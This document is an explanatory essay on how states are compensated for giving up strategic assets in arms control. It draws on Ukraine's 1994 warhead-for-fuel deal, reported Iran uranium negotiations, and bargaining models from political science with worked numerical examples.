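# Compensating a state for giving up a strategic asset in arms control agreements

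## What is given up, and why payment comes into it

Under the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), Ukraine agreed to send every nuclear warhead on its territory to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, the United States would give at least $175 million towards dismantling Ukraine's nuclear forces, and both would promise to respect Ukraine's borders.

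Ukraine gave up a strategic asset, meaning something a state holds that strengthens its position in war or in bargaining. Examples include warheads, enriched uranium, air bases and, in recent proposals, large stocks of AI chips. Compensation in arms control is a benefit that one party gives another on condition that the other surrenders or limits such an asset. It may be a side payment, such as money, fuel, debt relief, trade access or technology, or a replacement asset, which does the job of the surrendered one with less danger to the other side. The condition is essential, so loosely tied aid meant to shape a country's policy over many years is not compensation. Elliott, writing on economic carrots and sticks, distinguishes such aid from incentives that a state offers inside a bargain, expecting some movement in return.

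Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies over their military forces. The best-known statement of this idea is in Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. In a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they describe the military relation between rivals as "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither seeks, to cut the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls how strange this sounded at the time. Even hardened cold warriors granted that the superpowers shared some interests, but Schelling and Halperin located those interests in military policy, where most people saw the sharpest conflict.

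Arms control does not require equal terms. *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz 2009) defines it broadly, to cover any deal in which states regulate part of the military power they have or could build. The book distinguishes arms control from disarmament, whose supporters treat smaller forces as the goal. An arms control agreement could even let some forces grow if that made war less likely. This definition is broad enough to include a deal in which one state gives up weapons in exchange for money.

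### Three reasons to accept a limit

A state may accept a limit because its rival accepts the same one, because it fears the consequences of refusing, or because somebody compensates it.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly relied on matching limits, so each side got reductions from the other in return for its own. START II, which they signed in January 1993, limited each to 3,000 to 3,500 strategic warheads, according to Equipo Nizkor's copy of *The Trilateral Process*, a history by Steven Pifer, who worked on the Ukrainian negotiations for the American government.

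Threats can be slow or immediate. An HCSS brief on European security describes a "competitive" approach to arms control, in which a state negotiates once it recognises that its long-term security will keep getting worse unless it acts now to stabilise the military balance. Its rivals can hasten that moment by investing in weapons of their own. The American position towards Iran in 2026 was more direct. Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) reported that President Trump had kept open the option of military action if Tehran refused the terms of a full agreement.

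Compensation usually comes up because matching limits do not suit both states. Suppose one state has 1,000 warheads and its rival has 100. Under a common ceiling of 100, the larger state would have to give up 900 warheads and the smaller state none, so the larger one has little reason to sign. If each instead cuts by half, the larger keeps 500 and the smaller keeps 50, which may be too few to survive a surprise attack and still deter one. No single rule treats the two states alike in every respect they care about. HCSS notes that the United States wants China in any future agreement and that China has shown no interest. This is probably partly because China's arsenal is much smaller than the American or Russian one.

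Matching cuts are impossible when only one party holds the asset, or when the other party does not intend to give up its own. Ukraine was to give up all of its roughly 1,900 strategic warheads while Russia remained a nuclear power. Iran has uranium that Washington wants diluted, but no American offer includes a matching cut in American uranium. In such cases, the state giving up the asset has to receive something else in return.

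The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 combines unequal limits with compensation. Five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons under the treaty and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept safeguards, which are checks on their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) describes the treaty as promoting power reactors in exchange for those safeguards. Sagan also notes a drawback, which is that reactors spread the skills and equipment that a weapons programme needs. By the estimates he cites, some 57 states were running or building reactors in the mid-1990s, and about thirty had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash programme. Any member may leave the treaty on three months' notice by invoking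 its supreme national interest.

Most real agreements mix the three reasons. Ukraine received compensation, disarmed as part of wider reductions that also bound Russia and the United States, and faced threats. Pifer argues in Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* (2014) that if Ukraine had tried to keep the weapons, Russia would have applied every kind of pressure and Ukraine would have had no international support.

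It can be hard to tell a payment from a threat. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, Baldwin proposes comparing what the recipient gets with what it expected when the other side began to exert influence. Anything better than expected is a reward and anything worse is a punishment, so a $100 bonus is not a reward to a worker who expected $200. But expectations change, and a state can exploit this by imposing a punishment, waiting until the other side has come to expect it, and then offering to lift it as a reward.

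Whether Iran would be paid under a deal depends on the starting point used for comparison. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, relays a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, that a deal would release $6 billion to $9 billion of frozen Iranian funds and end an American naval blockade. These are rewards compared with Iran's position in November 2026, but they restore what it had before the freeze and the blockade. American and Iranian officials could therefore disagree in good faith about whether Washington was paying anything. The starting point can also shift later to the recipient's disadvantage, because once a government relies on a yearly payment, the payer can threaten to stop it.

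### What the asset is worth to its holder

A buyer needs to know what the holder would lose. A stock of enriched uranium is a good example because it is valuable in several ways. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in reactors and bombs, and enrichment raises that share. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20% uranium-235, and most power reactors run on fuel of roughly 3% to 5%. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more, and weapons designers generally want about 90%. Down-blending reverses enrichment by mixing the material with less enriched uranium, often the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, until it can no longer be used in a weapon.

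JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile* puts Iran's stock at 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains 240 kilograms of uranium-235. Suppose Iran diluted it with depleted uranium to 3.67%, the level to which the reported November proposal would let it keep enriching. If the depleted uranium holds about 0.3% uranium-235, the final mass M satisfies 0.0367M = 240 + 0.003(M − 400), which gives roughly 7,100 kilograms. A few strong people could move the current stock in small containers, but dilution would turn it into about seven tonnes of ordinary reactor material.

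Those seven tonnes would have a modest market value, at a rough guess some tens of millions of dollars. They amount to about a fourteenth of the 100 tonnes of LEU in the first consignment of fuel that Russia promised Ukraine, and less than one large power reactor takes in a year. The uranium in Ukraine's warheads was worth far more. Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament* reported the prospect of $1 billion in future profits from selling it for civilian use. Sale value therefore made up a real share of the price for Ukraine, but the billions under discussion with Iran must be paying for something else.

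Part of that is security value, the protection that the asset gives or that its holder believes it gives. Uranium enriched to 60% has already had nearly all of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade, so its holder could build a bomb much sooner than a state that starts from reactor fuel. Sagan describes the usual reasoning as a "security model", in which states seek nuclear weapons only when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in other ways. On this reading, South Africa destroyed its six bombs in 1991 because the danger of a Soviet-backed attack had all but vanished. Security value can thus fall without any payment, and it can also rise. After the US-Israeli war against Iran, officials in Tehran might conclude that their uranium failed to deter an attack, or that a finished weapon would have succeeded, and these conclusions imply very different prices.

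Bargaining value is what other states will give to see the asset gone, and it exists only because they worry about it. The interim accord of June 2026 named down-blending inside Iran, under IAEA supervision, as the minimum method for dealing with the uranium stock. Today.Az reported that the accord also opened the way to talks on a proposed $300 billion reconstruction and development fund if a full agreement followed. Nobody can say how much of such a sum is for uranium, because the package also covered oil exports and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In an interview reported by JNS, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the uranium issue "cannot be decided in isolation from the others". A buyer can also raise an asset's bargaining value by showing how badly it wants the asset. Pifer concedes in his longer history, in Equipo Nizkor's copy, that Washington's early fixation on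 the warheads may have led some Ukrainians to see them as a better bargaining chip.

The state also gives up standing, at home and abroad. Sagan argues that weapons programmes also serve domestic and bureaucratic interests, and that they can symbolise a state's modernity and identity. This helps explain Iran's insistence on diluting its uranium at home. Araghchi refused to let the uranium leave the country and asked for a "good, honorable and dignified agreement". Diluting it on site would let Iran keep its own material on its own soil, while shipping it to the United States would look much more like surrender. Trump said Iran had accepted the shipping plan, but Iran's foreign ministry disputed this. Security may also explain some of Iran's insistence, since a state that keeps its centrifuges and the diluted uranium could enrich it again.

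International standing is sometimes a reason to give up the asset. Ukraine's independence movement supported joining the NPT partly to gain international recognition, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*, although some Ukrainian politicians wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent against Russia. A buyer facing a divided government like this one can offer standing as part of the payment, and one faction will value it more than another.

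How much such offers can achieve depends on states' motives, which are still disputed. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* argues, in reply to Sagan, that domestic politics and international norms matter but that security considerations shape both. If that is right, even a generous offer of money and recognition will fall short when the holder feels exposed to attack. If Sagan is right that each of his models explains some cases well and others badly, a buyer has to find out which motive dominates in the state it is dealing with, and an offer that worked elsewhere is a poor guide.

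The four values cannot simply be added together, because a state can collect the sale value only by parting with the uranium, which means giving up most of the security value. Bargaining value raises a different problem. The state can benefit from it for years by negotiating without ever handing over the uranium, and may then prefer talks to a settlement.

### The working parts of an exchange

The parties to any such exchange have to agree on a price, a form of payment, an order of delivery and a way of checking. They cannot agree on a price if the most the buyer will pay is less than the least the holder will accept. The payment may not do what the asset did, as when a state that fears its neighbour gives up a deterrent and receives cash. Order matters because the party that moves first may get nothing in return, and Araghchi said that Washington had rejected a plan under which it would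 meet its commitments on one day and Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the next. Checking may fail because inspectors do not know how much material there was to begin with, which helps to explain why former officials quoted by Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, expected verifying Iran's uranium to be hard work after a gap in monitoring.

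## The price of a strategic asset and the problem of keeping the bargain

The most a buyer will pay and the least a giver will accept are their reservation prices, and the sums between them form the bargaining range. If a state would give up its enriched uranium for $5 billion and its rival would pay up to $8 billion, any sum in between leaves both better off than no deal. If the giver's minimum is $9 billion, the range is empty, and even skilled diplomacy cannot find a price both will accept.

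In ordinary trade, the least a seller will accept and the most a buyer will pay depend on how much each values the good, and either can walk away. Powell (1996) contrasts this with bargaining "in the shadow of power", where a party that loses hope of a settlement can try to impose one by legal, political or military means. The least a state will accept for giving up an asset then depends on what it expects to happen if the talks fail. A government that expects air strikes on its enrichment plants will accept less than one that expects the dispute to drag on, and a buyer that fears the consequences of those strikes will pay more.

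Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that states that might fight always have some peaceful bargain available, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the first would win a war with a probability of 60%, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War is then worth 48 to the first state and 32 to the second, so both prefer any division that gives the first state between 48 and 68. Powell extends the argument to things that can't be divided, since the two states could draw lots with the same 60-40 odds and avoid the destruction of war. Not every asset is for sale, however, because the bargain that both states prefer to war may leave the asset with its holder if the holder values it more than any buyer does.

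### Why a state cannot sell it like a car

Drawing lots would fail because the loser could still go to war. Powell concludes that the difficulty usually lies in getting states to keep bargains that both prefer to fighting. In such a commitment problem, the bargain fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot credibly promise not to.

A state that surrenders warheads in return for payments gives up some of the power that made the buyer willing to pay, and no court has the authority to make the buyer continue. A year later, the buyer can cut the payments or attach new conditions. Someone who sells a car on credit, by contrast, can go to court if the payments stop, and having handed over the car doesn't make that any harder.

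In Powell's general account, two actors divide benefits that arrive every year. They can agree on this year's shares but cannot bind themselves to later ones. Each can also use force to secure an expected share, though doing so destroys some of the total. When power is shifting, the rising side has to promise the declining side generous future shares, but it will later be strong enough to break that promise. The declining side foresees this and may fight before it weakens further. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in a single period is larger than the surplus, which is the total to be divided minus the sum of what each side could secure by force.

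In one version of the model, both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, and war destroys a fraction d of the value at stake. A sudden shift of Δ in the probability of winning then leads to war if Δ(1 − d) > d. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war.

The sale of a strategic asset is a shift of this kind, made by agreement. A sale that cut the seller's chance of winning a war from 60% to 30% would pass the threshold. Unlike a state watching its rival's economy grow, the seller can prevent the shift by refusing to sell. The usual result is therefore probably that no sale takes place, and war is a danger mainly when the buyer would rather attack than tolerate the asset.

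*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models bargaining over something that is itself a source of strength. In each period, one state proposes a division of territory and the other accepts it or fights. The land each side holds in one period determines its odds of winning in the next. Fearon finds that war does not occur as long as a small transfer of land changes the odds only slightly, because the state making demands can always ask for an amount of land small enough that the other state prefers yielding to fighting.

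If the land adds little military strength, the concessions lead to a stable division, but if it adds a great deal, the state that started out smaller gradually loses nearly everything. War becomes possible when a small transfer causes a jump in strength, as when an army gets across a river or a mountain range. Arsenals may have such jumps too. Going from 1,000 warheads to 950 changes little, but giving up the last ten could remove a state's deterrent all at once, so the final part of a disarmament deal is probably the hardest to compensate for.

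Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states that fear a shift in power do not bargain over the shift itself. In his two-period model, they divide both a territory and the military resources that decide a war, and they never fight. The rising state gives up some of its future strength, so it cannot exploit its rival later. He mentions the French prime minister René Viviani, who on 30 July 1914 ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres along the whole German border. Germany declared war on France within the week, so such a gesture is not always enough. Chadefaux identifies several obstacles to such bargains, including third parties and domestic politics, and shows that Fearon's peaceful result requires both states to be equally patient.

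Chadefaux's result and the problem of the unpaid giver both arise because surrendering an asset reduces the harm the giver can do. This makes the giver's promise of good behaviour believable, but it also undermines the buyer's promise to pay, which was believable because the giver could do that harm.

### Spaniel's model of a buyout

William Spaniel, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, recalls in *Bargaining over the Bomb* watching President Obama urge Iran in 2009 to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear programme. Spaniel took the speech for a ploy because, under the theory he had learned, strong states have no reason to make concessions to weak ones. He set out to prove that such deals must fail, but his model showed that they could work.

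*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) sets out the full model, a bargaining game without a final round. A rising state can build nuclear weapons at a cost, and a declining state can offer concessions or threaten a preventive war. The game has three main outcomes. If the threat of preventive war is credible, the rising state does not build. It also does not build if the weapons cost too much. In both cases the declining state does not need to offer concessions, as *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a page on Spaniel's teaching site Game Theory 101, points out. Between these extremes, the declining state immediately offers concessions in line with the value of the programme, and the rising state accepts.

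Such a deal lasts because the rising state would start building weapons if the concessions stopped. Both sides would then lose the money spent on building, which the deal saves for them to share. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about an early version of the model, stresses that the buyer has to pay in every period and gets another period without the weapons each time. The rising state must be able to afford to build, but the cost must be high enough that it would rather not. If weapons are too cheap, the rising state can demand more than the buyer is willing to pay.

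Spaniel applies the model to Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Egypt, and to the Cold War U.S. allies South Korea, Australia and Japan. Most of these states had no finished weapons to hand over. For a state that does have them, the equivalent of the cost of building is the rebuild cost, which is the money, time and risk involved in getting the asset back.

Theories differ on what makes the giver keep its word. *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) presents a theory in which a deal is possible only if costly conflict would follow without one. Deals are then most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and unlikely in between. The threat behind a late deal is immediate conflict, a harsher punishment than the one behind an early deal. In the middle range of Spaniel's model, by contrast, the buyer never has to threaten war, because losing the concessions is punishment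 enough. A real buyer may well rely on both the threat of war and the threat of withdrawing concessions.

### A simplified version with numbers

A much simpler model than Spaniel's is enough to show how the payment depends on the rebuild cost. It has four quantities:

- x is what the giver receives each year for going without the asset.
- y is what the asset would be worth to the giver each year if it had it.
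- k is the rebuild cost, which the giver pays once.
- δ (delta) is the weight that the giver puts on next year compared with this year. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year counts as 9 today.

Suppose a giver that decides to rebuild takes this year's payment, spends k, and has the asset from next year, when the payments stop.

If it abstains for good, it receives x + δx + δ²x + …, which adds up to x/(1 − δ).

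If the state rebuilds, it receives x − k now and y in every later year, for a discounted total of x − k + δy/(1 − δ).

Abstaining is at least as good when

x/(1 − δ) ≥ x − k + δy/(1 − δ).

Subtracting x from both sides gives

δx/(1 − δ) ≥ δy/(1 − δ) − k.

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ)/δ gives

x ≥ y − k(1 − δ)/δ.

The giver therefore needs yearly compensation equal to the asset's yearly value, y, minus an amount that rises with the cost of rebuilding it, k. If y = 10 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, that amount is one ninth of k. The giver then needs about 9.4 a year if rebuilding costs 5, and about 7.8 if it costs 20. If rebuilding costs 90, the giver needs nothing, because rebuilding would cost as much as all the asset's future benefits are worth.

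There is also a limit to what the buyer will pay. Suppose the asset in the giver's hands would cost the buyer w a year. If the buyer keeps paying x a year, its total cost is x/(1 − δ). If it stops, it saves this year's payment but faces the rebuilt asset from next year, at a total cost of δw/(1 − δ). It therefore keeps paying only while x is no more than δw. With w = 10, the limit is 9 a year. If rebuilding costs 20, the giver needs at least 7.8, so the two can agree on any payment from 7.8 to 9. If rebuilding costs 5, the giver needs 9.4, which is more than the buyer will pay. A deal would then be possible only if the asset cost the buyer at least 10.5 a year.

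This helps to explain the claim in *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016) that making weapons more expensive to build, as the non-proliferation regime tries to do, often leaves both sides better off, including the state that might have built them. The simplified version shows one way this could happen. If a state does not yet have the asset and building it costs 5, there is no deal, so the state builds, and its position is worth 90 − 5 = 85. If the cost rises to 20, a deal becomes possible, and at 8.8 a year it is worth 88 to the state. The buyer also gains, because it pays a total of 88 and avoids a loss of 90. However, the state gains only if it gets a good price. At the minimum of 7.8 a year, it would have been better off with cheap weapons and no deal.

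### One payment or many

Suppose the buyer makes a single payment of 100, the value of 10 a year forever at δ = 0.9. The giver keeps this money whatever it does next. If rebuilding costs 20, the giver can then regain an asset worth 90, for a profit of 70. A buyer that foresees this will not pay the 100. Yearly payments avoid the problem because the giver loses all the later ones if it rebuilds, so payment has to be ongoing where rebuilding is affordable.

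At a rebuild cost of 90, the buyer need not worry that the giver will rebuild, but it also has no reason to keep paying. The giver's position can weaken at lower rebuild costs too. Suppose a state agrees to disarm for 9 a year when its rebuild cost is 20, and dismantling its factories then raises the cost to 60. The buyer can now cut the payment to 3.3 a year, and the giver will still do better by accepting the cut than by rebuilding. An irreversible surrender is therefore hard to combine with a continuing payment.

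Spaniel treats this as one of the two main reasons states build nuclear weapons even when acceptable bargains exist. A state that expects to lose the ability to build knows that its rival will then stop making concessions, whatever it promises today. The state can lose that ability for political as well as technical reasons. *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel 2015) considers a rival that cannot yet credibly threaten preventive war, for instance because it is still exhausted from an earlier war, but will be able to later. The other state then has a "window of opportunity" in which it must build or go without concessions afterwards. Spaniel's book illustrates this with the origins of the Cold War.

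One partial solution is to combine the two forms of payment. The giver's asset is worth 100 to it before the surrender. If rebuilding the asset would cost 20, the buyer must pay at least 7.8 a year after the surrender, which is worth 78 in total, and an initial payment of 22 would make up the difference. The initial payment does not give the giver a reason to rebuild, because it keeps the 22 whether or not it does so. If rebuilding would cost 90, the buyer has to pay the whole 100 at the start. The giver should therefore want a larger share of the price in advance when the surrender is harder to reverse.

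The initial payment in this solution exposes the buyer to the risk of moving first. The total price is also higher than for a programme that has not started, because the giver has already paid to build the asset and there is no saving to share. A deal requires a buyer who loses more from the asset than its holder gains. In the example, the price adds up to 100 however the parties divide it over time, so the buyer has to lose more than 10 a year.

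The giver could also keep part of what it would need to rebuild. Volpe argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that states which can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium often stop short of a weapon because the technology helps them win concessions from allies and adversaries. A state that gives up its uranium but keeps its centrifuges preserves some of this leverage. The buyer gets less for its money, since it must accept a shorter route to breakout, a dash to regain or exceed what the agreement limits. Each side will want a different rebuild cost, and they may have to negotiate over it as hard as over the payment.

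### What the simple model leaves out

The buyer in these examples knows what the asset is worth to the giver. Real buyers have to guess, which tempts them to offer too little. Suppose the rebuild cost is 20 and the buyer cannot tell whether the asset is worth 10 a year to the giver or only 6. An offer of 7.8 a year satisfies the giver in either case and costs the buyer 78 in total. An offer of 3.8 a year satisfies the giver only if the asset is worth 6. It costs the buyer 38 if the giver accepts and about 94 if the giver rebuilds. At even odds the low offer costs 66 on average, so the buyer will take the risk. It will offer 7.8 only if it thinks the chance that the asset is worth 10 to the giver is above about 71%. A rational buyer may therefore make an offer that might fail even when a safe one is available.

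Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, reach a more pessimistic result. Their buyer does not know how much the other state wants weapons or whether it has already armed. They find no equilibrium in which both sides act predictably and the buyer pays. If the buyer were sure to pay, the other state could collect without the expense of arming. But a buyer that knew the state was unarmed would offer nothing, so payments appear only when the buyer cannot tell whether the state has armed. Much of the contrast with Spaniel probably comes from timing, because Benson and Wen's game ends after one offer and an unarmed state has no later chance to build, which leaves it nothing to threaten with.

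Governments also change, and a new one may not honour the old one's promises. In the simplified version, let q be the chance each year that a new government in the buyer's country ends the payments for good, after which the giver rebuilds at a cost of 20. The giver's minimum then rises from 7.8 to 7.8/(1 − q). A one-in-ten chance raises it to 8.6, still below the buyer's limit of 9. A one-in-five chance raises it to 9.7, which makes the deal impossible even if the present government is sincere. A change of government on the giver's side matters too, because new leaders may value the asset more than those who sold it did.

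Third parties also complicate the bargain. A deterrent may protect its holder against several states when only one is offering to pay. The value y then includes protection against neighbours that have promised nothing and may become more demanding once the asset is gone. The buyer's allies, meanwhile, may benefit from the surrender without sharing the cost, and payment may encourage other states to start their own programmes.

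In the simple model, the buyer always notices rebuilding in time to withhold the next payment. A state that rebuilt undetected could collect both x and y, which makes cheating more attractive. The inspections that would catch it also have costs.

### A long future and a slow agreement

In the models so far, concern for the future largely sustains the bargain. A buyer keeps paying because it cares about the years ahead, and a giver abstains because it wants the later payments. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that expecting a long future together can help states agree, but also gives them reason to bargain for longer because the terms will last. Earlier scholars of cooperation had concluded that this expectation makes agreement easier.

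His model has two phases. In the first, two states choose between two deals, each of which favours one of them. Each state holds out in the hope that the other will concede, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. Once one concedes, the second phase begins. Each state is then tempted to cheat for short-term gain, but the threat of retaliation deters it.

The second phase works as earlier scholars expected. A deal is easier to enforce when states care more about the future, when they detect cheating sooner, when cheating brings less and when a breakdown would hurt more. If the two states are equally powerful, an even division is also easier to enforce than a lopsided one, since the state with the worse terms is more tempted to break them. But in the first phase, patience causes delay. If the states do not agree at once, the expected time until one gives in is

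g / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − g)],

where g is the difference in value between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs that the states bear without an agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. A low r means a patient state, and r = 0.1 is close to the δ of 0.9 used above. With g = 0.2 and costs of 0.5 each, the expected delay is about 1.1 years at r = 0.1. At r = 0.02 it is about 5.6 years. A patient state gains more from winning the better deal and loses less by waiting for it.

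States have another reason to wait when they don't know how much the other side loses by going without an agreement. In a second version of the model, each state knows only its own loss, and states with small losses hold out longest. A state can therefore refuse an offer to show that it can manage without an agreement. When losses range from 1 to 2 and r is 0.1, a state with a loss of 1.5 holds out for about four years before conceding.

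Fearon's model allows only two deals, but real negotiators can usually settle on something in between. He points out that they often don't do this smoothly, perhaps because every new offer requires agreement among ministries and interest groups at home. He also thinks his theory explains the early Cold War arms competition better than the older view does.

One of his results is that states tend to settle sooner when an agreement will matter for a shorter time, because less depends on the terms. Negotiators who are stuck may therefore find a five-year deal easier to reach than a permanent one. In a buyout, however, a giver that knows when the payments will end has reason to start rebuilding in the final year, unless both sides expect to renew.

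Fearon also warns against reading too much into the negotiations that historians can observe. States that expect no agreement to be enforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, so serious talks mostly occur where the parties think they can deal with cheating. Disagreement over terms will therefore look like the main obstacle in the historical record, even if the difficulty of enforcement prevented many other deals from being seriously negotiated.

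## Paying in money and fuel: Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine's agreement of January 1994 shows how negotiators can put a price on a nuclear arsenal. The case is unusual because Ukraine guarded and serviced the weapons it was giving up but probably could not fire them on its own.

### What Ukraine held and who controlled it

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine. Ballistic missiles carried 1,240 of them, with six on each of 130 older SS-19s and ten on each of 46 modern SS-24s. The other 670 or so were for cruise missiles that 44 long-range bombers could launch. According to Pifer's *The Trilateral Process*, Britain, France and China together had considerably fewer warheads.

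Ukraine also held tactical warheads, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. A 1996 White House fact sheet, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), puts their number at about 2,500, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative puts it between 2,650 and 4,200. Russia had removed all of them by May 1992, before the two governments had settled whether Ukraine would be compensated for them.

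The sources disagree about who could have launched the strategic weapons. Moscow and Kyiv said that a missile launch from Ukraine required orders from both Russian headquarters and the Ukrainian president. One participant in the negotiations recalled President Leonid Kravchuk holding out an envelope that he said contained the launch codes. Budjeryn and Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, write that operational control stayed in Moscow. Both accounts imply that Ukraine could not launch alone, but they seem to differ over whether Russia technically needed Ukraine's consent or had only promised to ask for it.

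Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads. The soldiers who guarded them had taken oaths to Ukraine, and American officials did not learn until the autumn of 1993 that there were no Russian guards at the storage bunkers. Russian commanders were not especially worried, since they had served with these officers in the Soviet forces, but they had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution. According to the Belfer Center paper, Ukraine had the scientists and technology to develop what it lacked in a relatively short time. The paper also mentions reports that Ukraine was trying to gain control of the launch systems.

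Even so, the weapons had little military value to Ukraine in the short run, because it could hardly deter Russia with missiles that needed a Russian order to launch. Soon after independence, officers of the rocket army based in Ukraine spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials working out what an independent force would require. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years at most, the tritium gas that boosts their explosive power decays, and Ukraine had no test site. An independent force would have cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions. The government never publicised this review, which would have shown buyers that Ukraine's reservation price was low. Pifer suggests that publicising it might have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position.

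The warheads kept their bargaining value whether or not Ukraine could fire them, because other states stood to lose if they stayed in Ukraine. START I, the 1991 treaty that limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 strategic warheads each, could not enter into force until Ukraine joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state, because Russia had made that a condition. START II, which was to follow, would ban land-based missiles with several warheads, the type that most worried American planners. The United States also wanted NPT members to extend that treaty indefinitely in 1995. Ukraine could obstruct all of this by keeping the warheads.

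### From ownership to a price

Before they could agree on a price, the parties had to deal with who owned the warheads. Russia insisted that Ukraine did not, since a state that owned nuclear weapons could not join the NPT as a non-nuclear member. Many deputies in the Rada, Ukraine's parliament, replied that Ukraine could not promise to eliminate weapons it did not own. In July 1993 the Rada voted 226 to 15 to claim ownership.

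American officials mostly avoided the dispute over ownership by arguing that Ukraine had a right to the economic value of the HEU in the warheads, whoever owned the warheads themselves. Russia could therefore pay without conceding ownership. Because the payment was for economic value, the plutonium in some warheads added nothing to the price, as it had no legal commercial value. Russia accepted that the missiles and bombers were in practice Ukrainian property, which spared Russia the cost of destroying them. In the late 1990s it acquired some of them, usually by writing off Ukrainian debt.

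In April 1993, 162 of the Rada's 450 deputies signed a list of 13 preconditions for ratifying START I. According to the Arms Control Association, they wanted security assurances, foreign aid for dismantling and compensation for the nuclear material. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators were meanwhile working on a formula for that compensation. The Americans had suggested that Russia write off Ukrainian gas debts in return for the uranium, but Russia preferred to pay in reactor fuel.

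Kravchuk and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, endorsed that formula at Massandra, in Crimea, in September 1993. Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia within two years of ratifying START I. Russia would extract the HEU and return an equivalent amount of LEU as fuel, minus the cost of conversion. In a separate deal, Ukraine would sell its share of the Black Sea Fleet for relief from $2.5 billion of energy debt.

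The Massandra accords collapsed almost at once. Critics in Kyiv accused Kravchuk of giving up too much for too little, and Russian officials accused the Ukrainians of deleting the word "all" from the commitment to transfer the weapons. The timing also created a commitment problem. Russia wanted every warhead by 1997 but meant to spread the fuel deliveries over 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine to Offer Moscow a Deal on Nuclear Weapons* (1994). If Russia had delivered fuel at an even rate from 1994, Ukraine would have had about a fifth of it by the end of 1997, and no warheads left to withhold if the rest failed to arrive.

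On 18 November the Rada ratified START I, but with conditions that unsettled Washington and Moscow. One implied that Ukraine had to eliminate only 36% of its launchers and 42% of its warheads, leaving it with about 1,100 warheads. (The Arms Control Association dates these percentages to the April list, but the Los Angeles Times report, written weeks after the vote, supports the November date.) Another condition demanded payment for the uranium in the tactical warheads that had left Ukraine in 1992. American officials sometimes wondered whether President Kravchuk and the Rada were quietly coordinating. Even if they were not, Kravchuk could now argue that the Rada would never approve a cheaper deal.

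Valery Shmarov, Ukraine's chief negotiator, then proposed a trial exchange of a small number of warheads for the equivalent in fuel, with both sides delivering at the same time. He told the Los Angeles Times that this would assure Ukraine of being paid for the rest. He also indicated that 20 SS-24 missiles Ukraine had just begun to deactivate were due for maintenance anyway, and that Ukraine might reassemble them if the response was inadequate.

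Two issues remained when the three delegations met in Washington in early January 1994. Russia wanted a final date for the transfer, but Kravchuk did not want the Rada to know how soon that date was. Ukraine wanted payment for the tactical warheads, but Russia feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. The Americans suggested that the presidents put both commitments in private letters. Kravchuk promised to transfer all the warheads within 28½ months of 14 January, which meant by 1 June 1996. The 28½-month period is given in the National Security Archive's copy of a record of the presidents' meeting. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical weapons, with the sum to be settled within four months.

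The agreement nearly collapsed two days before the signing. When President Clinton stopped in Kyiv on 12 January, Kravchuk was having second thoughts. Clinton warned him that backing out could do major damage to Ukraine's relations with the United States, and Kravchuk relented.

### Half a tonne of fuel per warhead

The annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* sets out the first tranche, an instalment of the surrender or payment that is tied to one from the other side. Within ten months, Ukraine would transfer at least 200 warheads from its SS-19 and SS-24 missiles, and Russia would deliver fuel assemblies containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to help pay for transport, dismantling and fuel production.

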